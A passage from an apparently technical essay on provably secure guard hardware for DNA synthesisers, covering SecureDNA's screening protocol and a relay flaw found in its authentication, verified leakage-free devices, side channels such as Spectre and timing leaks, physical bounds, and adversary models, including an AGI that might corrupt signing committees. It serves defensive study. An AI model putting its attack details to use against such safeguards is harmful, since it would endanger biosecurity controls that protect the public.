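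A commenter who favours proof-carrying code described a similar difficulty outside biology. Programmers can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never drives two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that no series of ordinary, permitted requests from the program will trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, they would need a model of every system the program might reach, including bugs that nobody has discovered. The commenter thought it much more feasible to prove that a program resists attack than to prove that it can't harm anything else. Proving that DNA is harmless is the harder kind of problem, because it would require a complete model of the living body that the DNA might harm, and nobody has one.

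In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took the other side of the lock bet, posed an exercise. He asked what world model and safety specification could block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist who works on preventing pandemics. The same viral gene might go into a vaccine in one laboratory and a weapon in another, so a rule based only on the sequence can't separate the two. The rule must also depend on who is ordering and what they are allowed to do. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. More computing power would help with the complexity, but it can't supply facts that nobody has measured.

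Omohundro agrees that nobody can reliably tell which sequences are harmful. He concludes that devices should be very conservative, and that whoever builds a system should have to demonstrate its safety. For DNA synthesis, he wants a governing body to sign the sequences it considers safe and the hardware to provably refuse all others, which is much simpler than a proof about biology. He notes that biohazard laboratories already need a committee's approval for risky work, while suppliers sell synthesisers with no controls on what the machines make.

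This is a good argument for the guard device, which does exactly that. It is also a retreat from designs that are provably safe for humans, because the proof now covers only the signature check, and people decide what to sign. An AGI could try to corrupt committee members, just as Tegmark and Omohundro feared it would corrupt human guards. But unlike a lone guard at a laboratory door, a committee at least has time to deliberate and can require several signatures.

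### SecureDNA

SecureDNA, a working system that Esvelt helped design, already faces most of these problems. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a free service that checks DNA orders against a database of known hazards. Both the orders and the database must stay secret, because an order may be a customer's trade secret and the list of hazards could help an attacker.

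It does this by comparing scrambled versions of the sequences. The software at the synthesiser cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and treats each piece $s$ as follows:

1. It converts the piece into a number $M(s)$, called a hash.
2. It picks a random number $\beta$ and sends $M(s)^\beta$ to a group of computers called keyservers.
3. The keyservers raise this to a secret power $k$ and return $M(s)^{\beta k}$.
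4. The software removes $\beta$, which leaves $M(s)^k$, and sends the result to the database.
5. The database holds $M(h)^k$ for every hazard $h$ and reports whether there is a match.

An example with small numbers shows why the keyservers learn nothing about the order. Suppose that only remainders after division by 23 count, and that $k = 4$. For a piece with hash 2, the software might pick $\beta = 3$ and send $2^3 = 8$. The keyservers compute $8^4 = 4{,}096$, which leaves a remainder of 2, and send that back. Exponents repeat every 11 steps here, so raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3 (because $3 \times 4 = 12 = 11 + 1$). The software therefore raises the returned 2 to the power 4 and gets 16, which is the hash raised to the power $k$. But a piece with hash 3 and $\beta = 10$ would also have produced 8, since $3^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 8. Secrecy by comparison between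 runs holds exactly here, because each usable hash produces 8 with the same probability, so seeing an 8 does not help a keyserver tell the hashes apart.

The keyservers also illustrate the always/never conflict. Each holds only a share of $k$, and a set number of them must cooperate to use $k$. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five are enough. Screening continues if two keyservers fail, and a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about $k$. If all five had to cooperate, a thief would have to break into all of them, but a single failure would stop screening everywhere.

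SecureDNA's designers measured how often it wrongly refuses orders by running it on the sequences of more than 150,000 genes and short DNA strands that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made to order. It flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so the designers counted no random false alarms. They estimated that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. They also tested for wrong permissions by checking that it detected sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group control lists, but this test covers only hazards that someone has already listed.

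SecureDNA accommodates researchers like Esvelt through exemption tokens. For example, a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine can ask its biosafety officer to sign a token that covers dangerous strains of avian influenza. The researcher submits the token with the order and proves their identity with a hardware key or a one-time code. This meets part of Hatfield-Dodds's challenge by leaving the judgement about the research to a biosafety officer.

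The token resembles the guard device's authorisation, but the two systems have opposite defaults. The guard device blocks everything that the authority has not signed, so it holds up a new vaccine component that nobody has reviewed. SecureDNA permits everything that does not match its database, including new hazards that nobody has listed.

### What a formal analysis of SecureDNA found

Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025) carried out the first formal analysis of SecureDNA's protocols in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. The published descriptions did not state the security goals precisely or explain the protocols fully, so they first had to write the specification, reconstructing the protocols partly from about 64,000 lines of source code. They then used a tool that works out every essentially different way a protocol can run when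 an attacker controls the whole network but cannot break the cryptography.

They identified four goals, with these results for the version that they studied:

| Goal | Kind of requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the database's curator knows the hazards | Secrecy | Not formally analysed, but a flaw weakened a defence |
| Only the customer and the synthesiser know the order | Secrecy | Proved |
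| The synthesiser receives a valid answer | Safety | Formal version failed on the database's side |
| The synthesiser can tell whether an exemption is valid | Safety | Related formal requirement failed on the database's side |

All the failures involved the same flaw. When a synthesiser connects to a keyserver or the database, each side is supposed to prove its identity. The synthesiser did so by signing a message that did not name the server it was meant for. A corrupt keyserver could therefore pass the message on to an honest one and pose as the synthesiser. It could then use up the synthesiser's allowance of queries, which exists to stop anyone from discovering the hazards by trying huge numbers of sequences. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of the attack. They rated the risk as low because the attacker must first get a synthesiser to connect to a corrupt server, and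 SecureDNA's monitoring would probably detect the extra queries.

A very similar flaw in a well-known protocol from 1978 went unnoticed for 17 years until a researcher found it with an analysis tool. About five lines of code fixed the flaw in SecureDNA by making the signed messages identify both parties and the session. Sherman and colleagues proved that, with this change, each side can be sure of the other's identity, and SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0.

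SecureDNA had this flaw even though its central cryptography came with rigorous proofs. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, covers the keyservers' part of the calculation. According to Sherman and colleagues, it includes proofs of universal composability, a strong form of the comparison with an ideal device, meant to hold inside any larger system. But those proofs don't cover the separate protocol the machines use to identify each other, so they could not have exposed the flaw. An ideal device for the whole of SecureDNA would have had to include the limits on queries and the identity of whoever was asking.

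None of the four goals is a liveness requirement, and none requires that nobody make hazardous DNA. Sherman and colleagues consider it an inherent limitation that a malicious synthesiser can make any sequence. They add that an attacker could buy a machine for less than $50,000 or use a laboratory that does not screen its orders. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that any synthesiser that is not "hardware-locked" can opt out, and that no software can prevent this.

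A guard device could supply the missing lock. Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA has an optional mode in which the database signs a statement containing its answer and a hash of the query. The mode is meant to let providers prove that they screened an order, but a guard device could also require the signed statement before it sealed a start command. Most orders would then need no human approval, and the biosafety officer's token would authorise the exceptions. The designers would still have to prove that the hash in the statement matches the sequence the synthesiser is about to build.

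Even then, the proof would cover only the boundary. Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine screening, because new designs can perform a dangerous function without resembling anything in the database. A guard device could enforce every screening result perfectly and still let such a design through.

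## Modelling the device, from its logic down to its physics

The guard device's main rule is that no order runs unless the authority signed it. The device that enforces this rule contains a program, a processor, memory and a case, and nobody could reason about all of it in a single model. Engineers therefore describe a device in layers, each more detailed than the one above it.

| Layer | What it describes in the guard device | What it leaves out |
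|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which orders may start | How the device checks a signature |
| Program | The steps that check an order and seal a start command | The processor that carries them out |
| Instruction set | What each machine instruction does to memory and registers (the processor's small internal stores) | How long each instruction takes |
| Circuit description | The value of every register and wire in each clock cycle | Voltages, power use and anything that happens within a cycle |
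| Gates | The logic gates that carry out the circuit description | Where the gates sit on the chip |
| Layout | The shapes and positions of transistors and wires | Differences between one chip and the next |
| Materials | Currents, fields, heat and stress in silicon, metal and plastic | Impurities and wear that nobody has measured |

A formal model $D$ of the whole guard device would need all seven layers, and a proof linking each layer to the next.

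### Refinement and its blind spot

A refinement proof links two layers by showing that the more detailed model behaves only as the more abstract one allows. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines this for a processor, modelling both the instruction set and the circuit as state machines. The instruction set executes one instruction per step, while each step of the circuit lasts one clock cycle. The circuit's state also includes hidden parts such as the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. To compare the two, one ignores the hidden parts and looks at the circuit only when it completes an instruction. The circuit is correct if the states seen at those points are exactly those the instruction set prescribes, and if the visible registers and memory never change between completions.

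Refinements can be chained. If the circuit refines the instruction set, and the program refines the specification when it runs on that instruction set, then the circuit running the program refines the specification. The rule about unsigned orders is a safety requirement, so it also holds for the circuit running the program.

Each model in the chain still has to be accurate. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, examined a roughly 7,000-line formal model of an ARM instruction set. ARM's manual leaves the results of some instructions unknown in certain cases, and these results may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents them all by the same fixed constant. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that a certain instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think this flaw does little harm to the theorems researchers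 have proved with the model, but they found it only by reading the definitions very closely.

Secrecy can be lost even when every model is accurate. An instruction set usually lets the chip designer choose when the processor responds to an interrupt, a signal that makes it set its current program aside. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, consider a circuit that responds at once if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise waits. Both responses are allowed, so the circuit is a correct refinement of the instruction set, but anyone who watches the timing learns the bit. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a similar example in software, in which a function obeys the security policy when viewed as a whole but changes a counter midway, and another part of the system can see the change.

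The circuit leaks by using a secret to choose among behaviours that the instruction set permits, while the software leaks by exposing an intermediate step that does not appear when the function is viewed as a whole. A refinement that protects secrets must rule out both kinds of leak.

### Information-preserving refinement

In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Anish Athalye developed such a refinement for hardware security modules. These are small separate computers that hold keys and perform a few operations with them, so the guard device would be one.

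One of his examples is a module that stores a backup key and releases it to anyone who enters the right PIN, with a limit of ten wrong guesses. Suppose the PIN is 1337 and the program compares digits from left to right, stopping at the first mismatch. The guesses 0000 and 1234 both produce an error, as the specification requires, so a proof of ordinary correctness succeeds. But the second error arrives slightly later because the first digit matched.

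Leaks like this can enter at any layer. A programmer can write careful code that always takes the same time, only for the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, to add a shortcut that depends on a secret. This happened to an implementation of the encryption scheme Kyber. On some processors, multiplication itself takes longer for some numbers than for others. Athalye's definition therefore compares the bottom layer directly with the top one:

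1. The specification is a state machine that accepts commands and returns responses. It has no notion of time.
2. The device is a state machine whose inputs and outputs are the signals on its wires in every clock cycle. A late answer is simply a different output.
3. A program called the driver translates each command into wire signals and translates the signals that come back into a response. It describes how an honest computer uses the device.
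4. A program called the emulator has to imitate the device's wires. It can send commands to the specification and read the responses, but it cannot see the secrets inside.
5. The device passes if there is an emulator for which nobody can tell the two arrangements apart, whatever mixture of commands and raw signals they send.

In symbols, a device $M_i$ is an information-preserving refinement of a specification $M_s$, given a driver $d$, if

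$$\exists e:\quad \text{real}(M_i, d) \approx \text{ideal}(M_s, e)$$

where $e$ is the emulator and $\approx$ means that both sides can produce exactly the same sequences of inputs and outputs.

No emulator exists for the leaky PIN module. An emulator would receive the same error from the specification for 0000 and 1234, but would have to delay one answer more than the other without knowing which. If the module always takes the same number of cycles to reject a guess, an emulator can query the specification, wait that many cycles and return the answer.

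This again compares the device with an ideal one, but with exact equality in place of a small probability $\varepsilon$. Athalye can require equality because his specifications include the cryptography. The specification for a signing module computes signatures with the secret key, so the proof shows that the device reveals nothing beyond those signatures. A separate cryptographic proof is needed to show that the signatures themselves don't help a forger.

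### The devices that Athalye verified

A 40-line specification and a complete chip differ too much to connect in one proof. Athalye proved that information-preserving refinements can be chained, and used five layers: the specification, a program written in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, its machine instructions, and the circuit with the program stored inside. Existing verified compilers handled two of the four steps between layers. For the last step, a tool simulated the circuit cycle by cycle with symbols in place of the secrets, so that one simulation covered every possible key.

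Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues report four verified devices in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*. The devices combine two applications, one that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords, with two open-source processors, Ibex and the simpler PicoRV32.

| | Certificate signer | Password hasher |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40 lines | 30 lines |
| Software | 2,300 lines | 1,000 lines |
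| Hardware with Ibex | 13,500 lines | 13,500 lines |
| Hardware with PicoRV32 | 3,000 lines | 3,000 lines |
| Proof about the application | 500 lines | 200 lines |
| Computer time to verify the Ibex version | 80 hours | 6 minutes |

The hardware proof for Ibex took about 310 more lines. Switching to PicoRV32 took ten new lines and two hours of work, and left the rest of the proof largely unchanged. Writing and verifying the password hasher also took two hours once the tools existed. Athalye gives no comparable figure for the first application and processor because he developed them alongside the tools.

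The proofs influenced how the code was written. The certificate signer computes a signature even when one of its checks has failed, then overwrites the result with zeros, so that a failure takes as long as a success. Verification also made the device slower. It produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial modules, mainly because the verified compiler generates slower code than an ordinary one. This would still easily be fast enough for a guard device that handles a few DNA orders an hour.

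Several things remain outside the proof. Three different proof tools handled different parts, and only an argument on paper connects them. Athalye replaced Ibex's multiplier with a simpler one to speed up verification. He also had to choose a type of memory whose data sheet gives exact timings, because data sheets for ordinary flash memory do not. Most importantly, the attacker in his model can only set the input wires to ones and zeros and read the same from the output wires. The circuit description does not include power use or voltage, so the proof does not cover an attacker who measures the device's power use or applies 5 volts to a circuit built for 3.3.

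### Contracts about what a processor may leak

Athalye's method verifies one program on one chip, and the last link in the proof must be checked again whenever either changes. That suits a guard device, which may run the same program for as long as it is in use. A processor that runs many programs needs a more general guarantee.

A leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal. Reineke gives the example of a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Its contract could be "division reveals the divisor". Programmers then know to keep secrets out of divisors, and chip designers know not to let anything else affect the timing.

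A processor satisfies its contract if the following holds for every program and all public data $p$:

$$\big(\forall s, s':\ L(p,s) = L(p,s')\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall s, s':\ T(p,s) = T(p,s')\big)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are possible values of the secrets, $L$ is the list of everything the contract allows to leak, and $T$ is what an attacker can observe cycle by cycle. If the permitted leaks don't depend on the secrets, neither does the timing.

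Software proofs have long relied on informal contracts of this kind, and some were wrong for real chips. HACL\*, a verified cryptography library, relies on the assumption that multiplication always takes the same time. Athalye and colleagues point out that this assumption is false for the ARM Cortex-M3, so the library could leak secrets on that chip despite its proofs.

Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018, exploits the way many processors save time by starting on instructions before they know whether the program will need them. If a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading it, the processor may do the reading first, even when the position is outside the list and holds a secret. The processor then discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can recover the secret by timing later reads. Murray and van Oorschot observe that one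 could have built a model of the cache that left out starting instructions early, and proved that such reads never happen. The proof would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false for many modern processors.

Most commercial processor designs are secret, so outsiders cannot check them against a contract. Researchers instead work with open designs for RISC-V, a free instruction set. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) addresses how to derive a contract from an existing design. Earlier tools could check a design against a contract, but only under the assumption that the processor computed correctly.

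Lau and colleagues removed that assumption. They proved both correctness and the absence of unlisted timing leaks for a processor that runs part of the RISC-V instruction set, works on up to four instructions at once and predicts which instructions come next. Their proof uses an imaginary second copy of the processor, the shadow core, which contains dummy data instead of secrets and receives only the information that the contract allows to leak. They showed that the shadow core's timing always matches the real processor's, so the secrets cannot influence the timing.

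The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. Lau and colleagues began with the usual list of permitted leaks and could not complete the proof. The processor has a register that holds the address of the code to run after an interrupt, and a secret written there affects what the processor does next. Earlier work that verified software for RISC-V had missed this leak. Lau and colleagues completed the proof after adding it to the contract.

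They then verified an encryption program on the processor and combined the results into a single theorem about the program and the circuit. The contract no longer appears in that theorem, so a mistake in the contract could not make the theorem false. The theorem still relies on a simplified model of memory and on an unverified 200-line program that translates the design into a standard circuit language. It does not cover power use, timing differences within a clock cycle or physical access.

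### What HACMS showed

The best-known attempt to put verified software into real machines was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *flexHEG*, a talk about secure AI hardware, Davidad says that HACMS showed between 2013 and 2017 that people can build software systems with no exploitable bugs. He concludes that the best possible defender beats the best possible attacker "in the software domain". He excludes supply-chain attacks, electromagnetic attacks and physical access from that domain, and considers it less clear that anyone can secure hardware against the last two.

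The limitation to software matters even for attackers who never touch the machine. Spectre, which became public just after the period Davidad describes, can be used remotely against a program that has no bugs, because the flaw is in the processor.

Murray and van Oorschot describe the benefit of verified software more cautiously. Their main example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that its code meets its specification. In 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project states on its own website that the proofs don't guarantee this. They quote one of seL4's creators as saying that the proof lets people set aside 7,500 lines of C code and examine the assumptions instead. For a guard device, the main remaining concern would be the hardware.

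### From ones and zeros to voltages

Engineers already use formal checks for the first steps below the circuit description. Software translates the description into gates, and other software can prove that the gates are equivalent to the description. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) describes such techniques as well known at the lower layers, and gives the example of checking that a chip's layout matches its circuit diagram.

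Below the level of gates, a wire carries a continuously varying voltage, which the digital model represents as a one or a zero. In one common standard for 3.3-volt chips, a gate that sends a one must output at least 2.4 volts, and a gate that receives at least 2.0 volts must treat it as a one, so interference can lower the voltage by up to 0.4 volts without changing the bit. If a designer can prove that interference never exceeds this margin, or the corresponding margin for zeros, and that every voltage settles before the next clock cycle, then the digital model correctly describes the circuit and the designer doesn't need to know the exact voltages.

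Omohundro argues that today's chips isolate these layers fairly well, so a layout that follows the manufacturer's design rules normally behaves as the digital model predicts. He adds that an attacker may be able to disturb a layer below, as in Rowhammer, where repeatedly reading some memory cells flips bits in their neighbours.

### Bounds without simulation

A simulation follows one possible history of a device, but an attacker can choose a different one. The voltage example avoids this problem by bounding every possible history. Omohundro recommends this approach for physical systems in general. There are two basic ways to obtain such bounds.

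One is to find a quantity that never changes, such as the total energy $E$ of Omohundro's weight on an ideal spring. If the weight has mass $m$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 = E$$

The first term depends on the speed $v$ and cannot be negative, so the distance $x$ from the resting point cannot exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$, however long the weight swings.

Suppose a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre holds a latch in the guard device's case, and the case opens if the latch moves 3 millimetres. Moving it that far takes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000 \times 0.003^2 = 0.0045$ joules. Shaking that puts less energy than this into the latch cannot open the case, whatever its rhythm. This holds even if an attacker times many small pushes to match the latch's natural frequency, an attack that a simulation of random knocks would probably miss. If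 the attacker can keep pushing indefinitely, the designer also has to prove that friction removes the energy before it builds up to 0.0045 joules.

The other way is to calculate with intervals, or more generally with enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain the true value. To subtract one interval from another, plain interval arithmetic assumes the worst combination:

$$[a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\ b-c]$$

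This rule gives $x - x$ the needlessly wide range $[-1, 1]$ when $x$ lies in $[0,1]$. Omohundro mentions two remedies. One is to split the interval. With ten pieces of width 0.1, each piece gives $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so the error shrinks by a factor of ten. Splitting takes much more computation with many variables, since ten pieces for each of six variables make a million combinations. The other remedy is to keep track of how the quantities are related.

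The second remedy would help with a part that the guard device might well contain. Suppose that two resistors halve a 5-volt supply so that a sensor can monitor it, and that each resistor may be up to 1% off its nominal value. The output voltage is

$$V = 5 \times \frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2} = \frac{5}{1 + R_1/R_2}$$

The first formula contains $R_2$ twice, and plain interval arithmetic gives a range of about 2.45 to 2.55 volts. The second contains each resistor once and gives 2.475 to 2.525 volts, which is the true range. If the sensor needed a voltage between 2.46 and 2.54, a prover using the first formula would reject a circuit that meets this requirement.

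### Is known physics enough?

All these bounds depend on physical laws and measured constants. Omohundro argues that the known laws are complete enough to support proofs about real objects, which critics of provable safety have denied. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. Carroll excludes black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and energies above $10^{11}$ electronvolts. That limit is far above the energies of chemical bonds, which are less than 10 electronvolts.

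An attacker would find it very hard to get outside those limits. The Large Hadron Collider goes beyond them, with collisions of about $10^{13}$ electronvolts, but it needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. Cosmic rays sometimes carry far more energy, though Omohundro thinks an adversary is unlikely to be able to produce them. He still expects a superintelligent AI to look for flaws in our physics, and wants people to be able to update their designs as knowledge improves.

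Other participants in the online discussion disputed that this helps. They pointed out that engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors rather than deriving their models from the Standard Model. Engineers often fit these simplifications to measurements because nobody can compute the answer from fundamental laws. One critic argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. The critic added that when engineers lack a good model, they overbuild until the unknown effects no longer matter.

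A defender of Carroll's claim answered that physicists know what each simplification omits and can calculate more accurately when they need to, but said they probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

Carroll may well be right, but to prove something about hardware, a designer also has to know how far the engineering model can be wrong about a particular resistor or glue. Knowing the fundamental laws does not provide that number. For example, physicists understand very well how a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, yet an ordinary circuit description leaves such events out.

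Omohundro says that engineers get their models and constants from both physical theory and experiment. He notes that experiments alone can support a guarantee about the probability of failure, provided the device later faces the same conditions as in the tests. But an attacker will look for other conditions. A bound based on measurements can therefore support a proof only within the tested range, and the designer has to show that the device either stays in that range or shuts down safely when it leaves.

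### Models of a sensor, a motor and a case

A physical part therefore needs a model with at least four elements: the states it can be in, the tolerances within which the manufacturer makes it, the range of conditions in which the model is valid, and a bound on the error within that range. For three parts of the guard device and its synthesiser, these might look as follows, with invented numbers:

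| | Temperature sensor | Pump motor in the synthesiser | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | True temperature, reported temperature, age | Position, speed, current, temperature | Temperature inside and out, force on the walls, intact or open |
| Tolerances | Calibration within 1 °C | Torque within 10% of nominal | Walls 2.0 mm thick, give or take 0.1 mm |
| Valid range | −40 to 125 °C, for ten years | 11 to 13 volts, up to a stated load | Forces up to 500 newtons, outside temperatures up to 300 °C |
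| Error bound | Report within 2 °C of the truth, at most half a second late | Stops within a tenth of a turn after losing power | Inside warms by at most 10 °C per second |

Outside its valid range, the model should allow the part to do anything. Assuming that an overheated sensor always reports its maximum would repeat the ARM model's mistake of using a fixed constant for results that could vary.

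These error bounds let the designer connect the physical parts to the digital proof. Suppose the processor's circuit description is valid only up to 85 °C, and the guard device should shut down before the processor gets hotter than that. The sensor may read up to 2 °C too low, and the temperature inside may rise by another 5 °C in the half second before its report arrives. The guard device must therefore shut down when the sensor reports 78 °C, or at a lower reading if shutting down takes time. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot heat the outside of the case above 300 °C. No model of the device can justify that assumption, because it concerns what the attacker can do.

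## Modelling the adversary by access and resources

The guard device's shutdown temperature is safe only if nobody heats the case above 300 °C. Limits like this belong in the adversary class $A$, which specifies what attackers can access and what resources they can use, but does not need to limit how clever they are.

### Covering every strategy

Anyone who plays noughts and crosses correctly will never lose, even to a superintelligence. One can prove this by checking every reply the opponent could make, without knowing how the opponent thinks. The proof assumes that the opponent follows the rules, which allow one mark per turn in an empty square, so it does not cover an opponent who alters the board in other ways.

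A security proof treats an attacker in the same way, as a function that gives the next action for every possible history:

$$a:\ \text{everything sent and seen so far} \;\mapsto\; \text{next action}$$

Brilliant and foolish attacks are both functions of this kind, so a theorem about all such functions also covers attacks that the proof's author could never have devised. Attackers may also act at random, but a random strategy amounts to choosing among fixed strategies at random, so its chance of success can't exceed that of the best of those fixed strategies.

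Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure". A system might withstand the attacks that actually occur in some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for someone with stated powers of computation and observation. A proof supports only the third claim, and it cannot establish that real attackers lack other powers.

Intelligence can still matter where a proof relies on a limit on computation. The authority's public key determines its secret signing key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the signing key by trying every candidate. Cryptographers therefore prove that anyone who could forge a signature in a given number of steps could also solve a certain mathematical problem in about as many, and they assume that nobody can solve it that fast. Nobody has proved this assumption for any signature scheme in use, and a clever enough attacker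 might find a faster method. For several common schemes, mathematicians already know a fast method that would work on a large quantum computer. The theorem about the guard device therefore needs a mathematical assumption as well as the physical ones in $P$.

### Guessing a random code

A bound on guessing needs no such assumption. Suppose the synthesiser starts for anyone who enters the right code, the code was chosen at random from $N$ possibilities, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Then, as with the lock, $q$ guesses succeed with probability at most $q/N$, however clever the guesser is. At a million guesses per second, $10^{12}$ guesses take about 12 days. Against a 128-bit code, they succeed with probability at most about $3 \times 10^{-27}$, the same bound as for the guard device's seal.

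With a 32-bit code, $N$ is only about 4.3 billion, so the same $10^{12}$ attempts would cover every code more than 200 times. At a million guesses per second, a program that counts up from zero is sure to find the code within 72 minutes.

The fraction $q/N$ is pure mathematics, but it applies to a real device only if several claims about that device are true:

- **The code is random.** If the device derived its code from the millisecond at which someone first switched it on, an attacker who knew the date would have only 86.4 million candidates to try. More generally, if no code has a probability above $p$, then $q$ guesses succeed with probability at most $qp$. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro warns that ordinary probability is adequate only for chance events that the adversary can't influence. Someone who can overheat a random-number generator may be able to bias it.
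- **A wrong guess reveals nothing else.** Timing differences, for example, could let the attacker find the code one byte at a time.
- **The device counts attempts correctly.** If it locks for good after ten wrong guesses, even a 32-bit code falls with a probability of only about 2 in a billion. But if the device announces each failure before recording it, an attacker can cut the power in between and keep guessing.
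- **The attacker has to ask the device.** Someone who has recorded a genuine sealed command can test candidate keys against it on their own computers, where no counter stops them. The length of the key and the attacker's computing power then set the limit.

### The fields of an adversary model

A usable adversary class has to cover at least the following fields. The entries for the guard device are invented.

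| Field | What the model must state | Possible entry for the guard device |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | What attackers can send and what traffic they see | Any message to the device, and all traffic on the laboratory's network |
| Physical access | None, nearby, possession, or opening the case | Possession for 30 days, including attempts to open the case |
| Observation | Which quantities they can measure, and how precisely | Timing to a nanosecond, power use, radio emissions |
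| Changes | What they can alter | Outside temperatures up to 300 °C, forces up to 500 newtons |
| Attempts | How many guesses the device will answer | $10^{12}$ |
| Time | How long the secrets must last | 20 years |
| Energy | How much they can direct at the device, and how fast | 10 megajoules, at up to 100 kilowatts |
| Equipment | Tools and computing power | Any tool within the limits above, and $10^{30}$ computing steps |
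| Insiders | Which people they control | All laboratory staff, and any two of the authority's five signatories |
| Manufacture | Which stages they can influence | The case and power supply, but not the chip |

Physical access changes many of the other entries. An attacker on the network can only exchange messages with the guard device, while one in the next room can also pick up its radio emissions. Someone who takes the device home controls its power supply and can work on it undisturbed. Opening the case exposes wires that an attacker might read directly with a fine needle, and cryptographers have proved that some circuits withstand a limited number of such needles.

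If an adversary model leaves out a capability, the proof covers only attackers who lack it, so the omission does not make the proof more general. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof that one program on an ARM processor leaks nothing to another. The model behind the proof describes registers, memory and little else, so an attacker in the model cannot measure time, and anyone who applies the theorem to a real processor assumes that real attackers cannot either.

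Proving a device secure against two kinds of attacker separately also doesn't prove it secure against an attacker with the abilities of both. Suppose measuring the device's power use reveals 88 of a code's 128 bits. An attacker who can take this measurement but gets only one attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries. An attacker who can't measure but gets $10^{12}$ attempts has the $3 \times 10^{-27}$ chance calculated above. An attacker who can do both has only $2^{40}$ candidates left and a 91% chance of success. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes that existing attack ratings hardly consider attacks with several parts.

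Engineers already write shorter profiles of this kind. OpenPRoT is an open-source project for the firmware that protects a computer's start-up, and its *Threat Model* lists attackers' access, proficiency, knowledge and equipment. It assumes that attackers may have both physical and remote access, and it treats the design as public, so only the signing keys count as critical knowledge. The profile includes proficiency because it follows a scale from smartcard certification, but a proof that covers all attacker strategies does not need that entry.

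### Attacker levels in certification

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, evaluators attack a product and score how much effort a successful attack takes. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, applies this method to sealed devices much like the guard device. An attack earns points once for the work of devising it and again for the work of repeating it on another unit from written instructions:

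| Factor | Easiest case | Points (devising + repeating) | Hardest case | Points (devising + repeating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 + 0 | Over a month | 5 + 7 |
| Expertise | No particular skill | 0 + 0 | Experts in several fields | 5 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 + 0 | Sensitive | 3 + 4 |
| Samples | A unit without its final software | 1 + 1 | A fully operational unit | 4 + 4 |

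Suppose an expert needs three weeks, public documents and a test unit to devise an attack on the guard device. That scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for the test unit. A moderately skilled person then repeats the attack on a working unit within a day, which scores 2 for time, 1 for expertise and 4 for the working unit. The total is 14, before adding points for equipment and the window of opportunity.

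GlobalPlatform lists the levels of the related smartcard scale as Basic (16 to 20 points), Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 or more). Time and expertise alone can contribute up to 29 points. A card can therefore earn a High rating mainly because an attack would occupy several kinds of human expert for months. If an AGI made expert work cheap and fast, the same attack could become easy without any change to the card or its score.

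ENISA's scale for sealed devices is built around human labour in other ways too. A day counts as eight hours, and evaluators divide unattended computer time by three because a computer can run around the clock. "Multiple expert" means experts in different fields, so the scale has no entry for a thousand experts in the same field working in parallel.

A score also reflects only the attacks that evaluators considered. According to ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers would exclude attacks that require Moderate or higher potential. Unlike certification, which samples possible strategies, a proof covers every strategy within its model.

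Designers of PCH can still learn from the distinction between devising an attack and repeating it. If every device shares one master key and an attacker extracts it, repeating the attack scores no points under ENISA's rules for smartcards, because the instructions can include the key. ENISA also explains that a week-long attack on a lost card is impractical if the card holds only its own key and the operator cancels it within days. If the card holds a key that the whole system uses, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile. Every guard device should therefore have its own key, which the authority and the synthesiser's maker can cancel.

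### Covert and overt attackers

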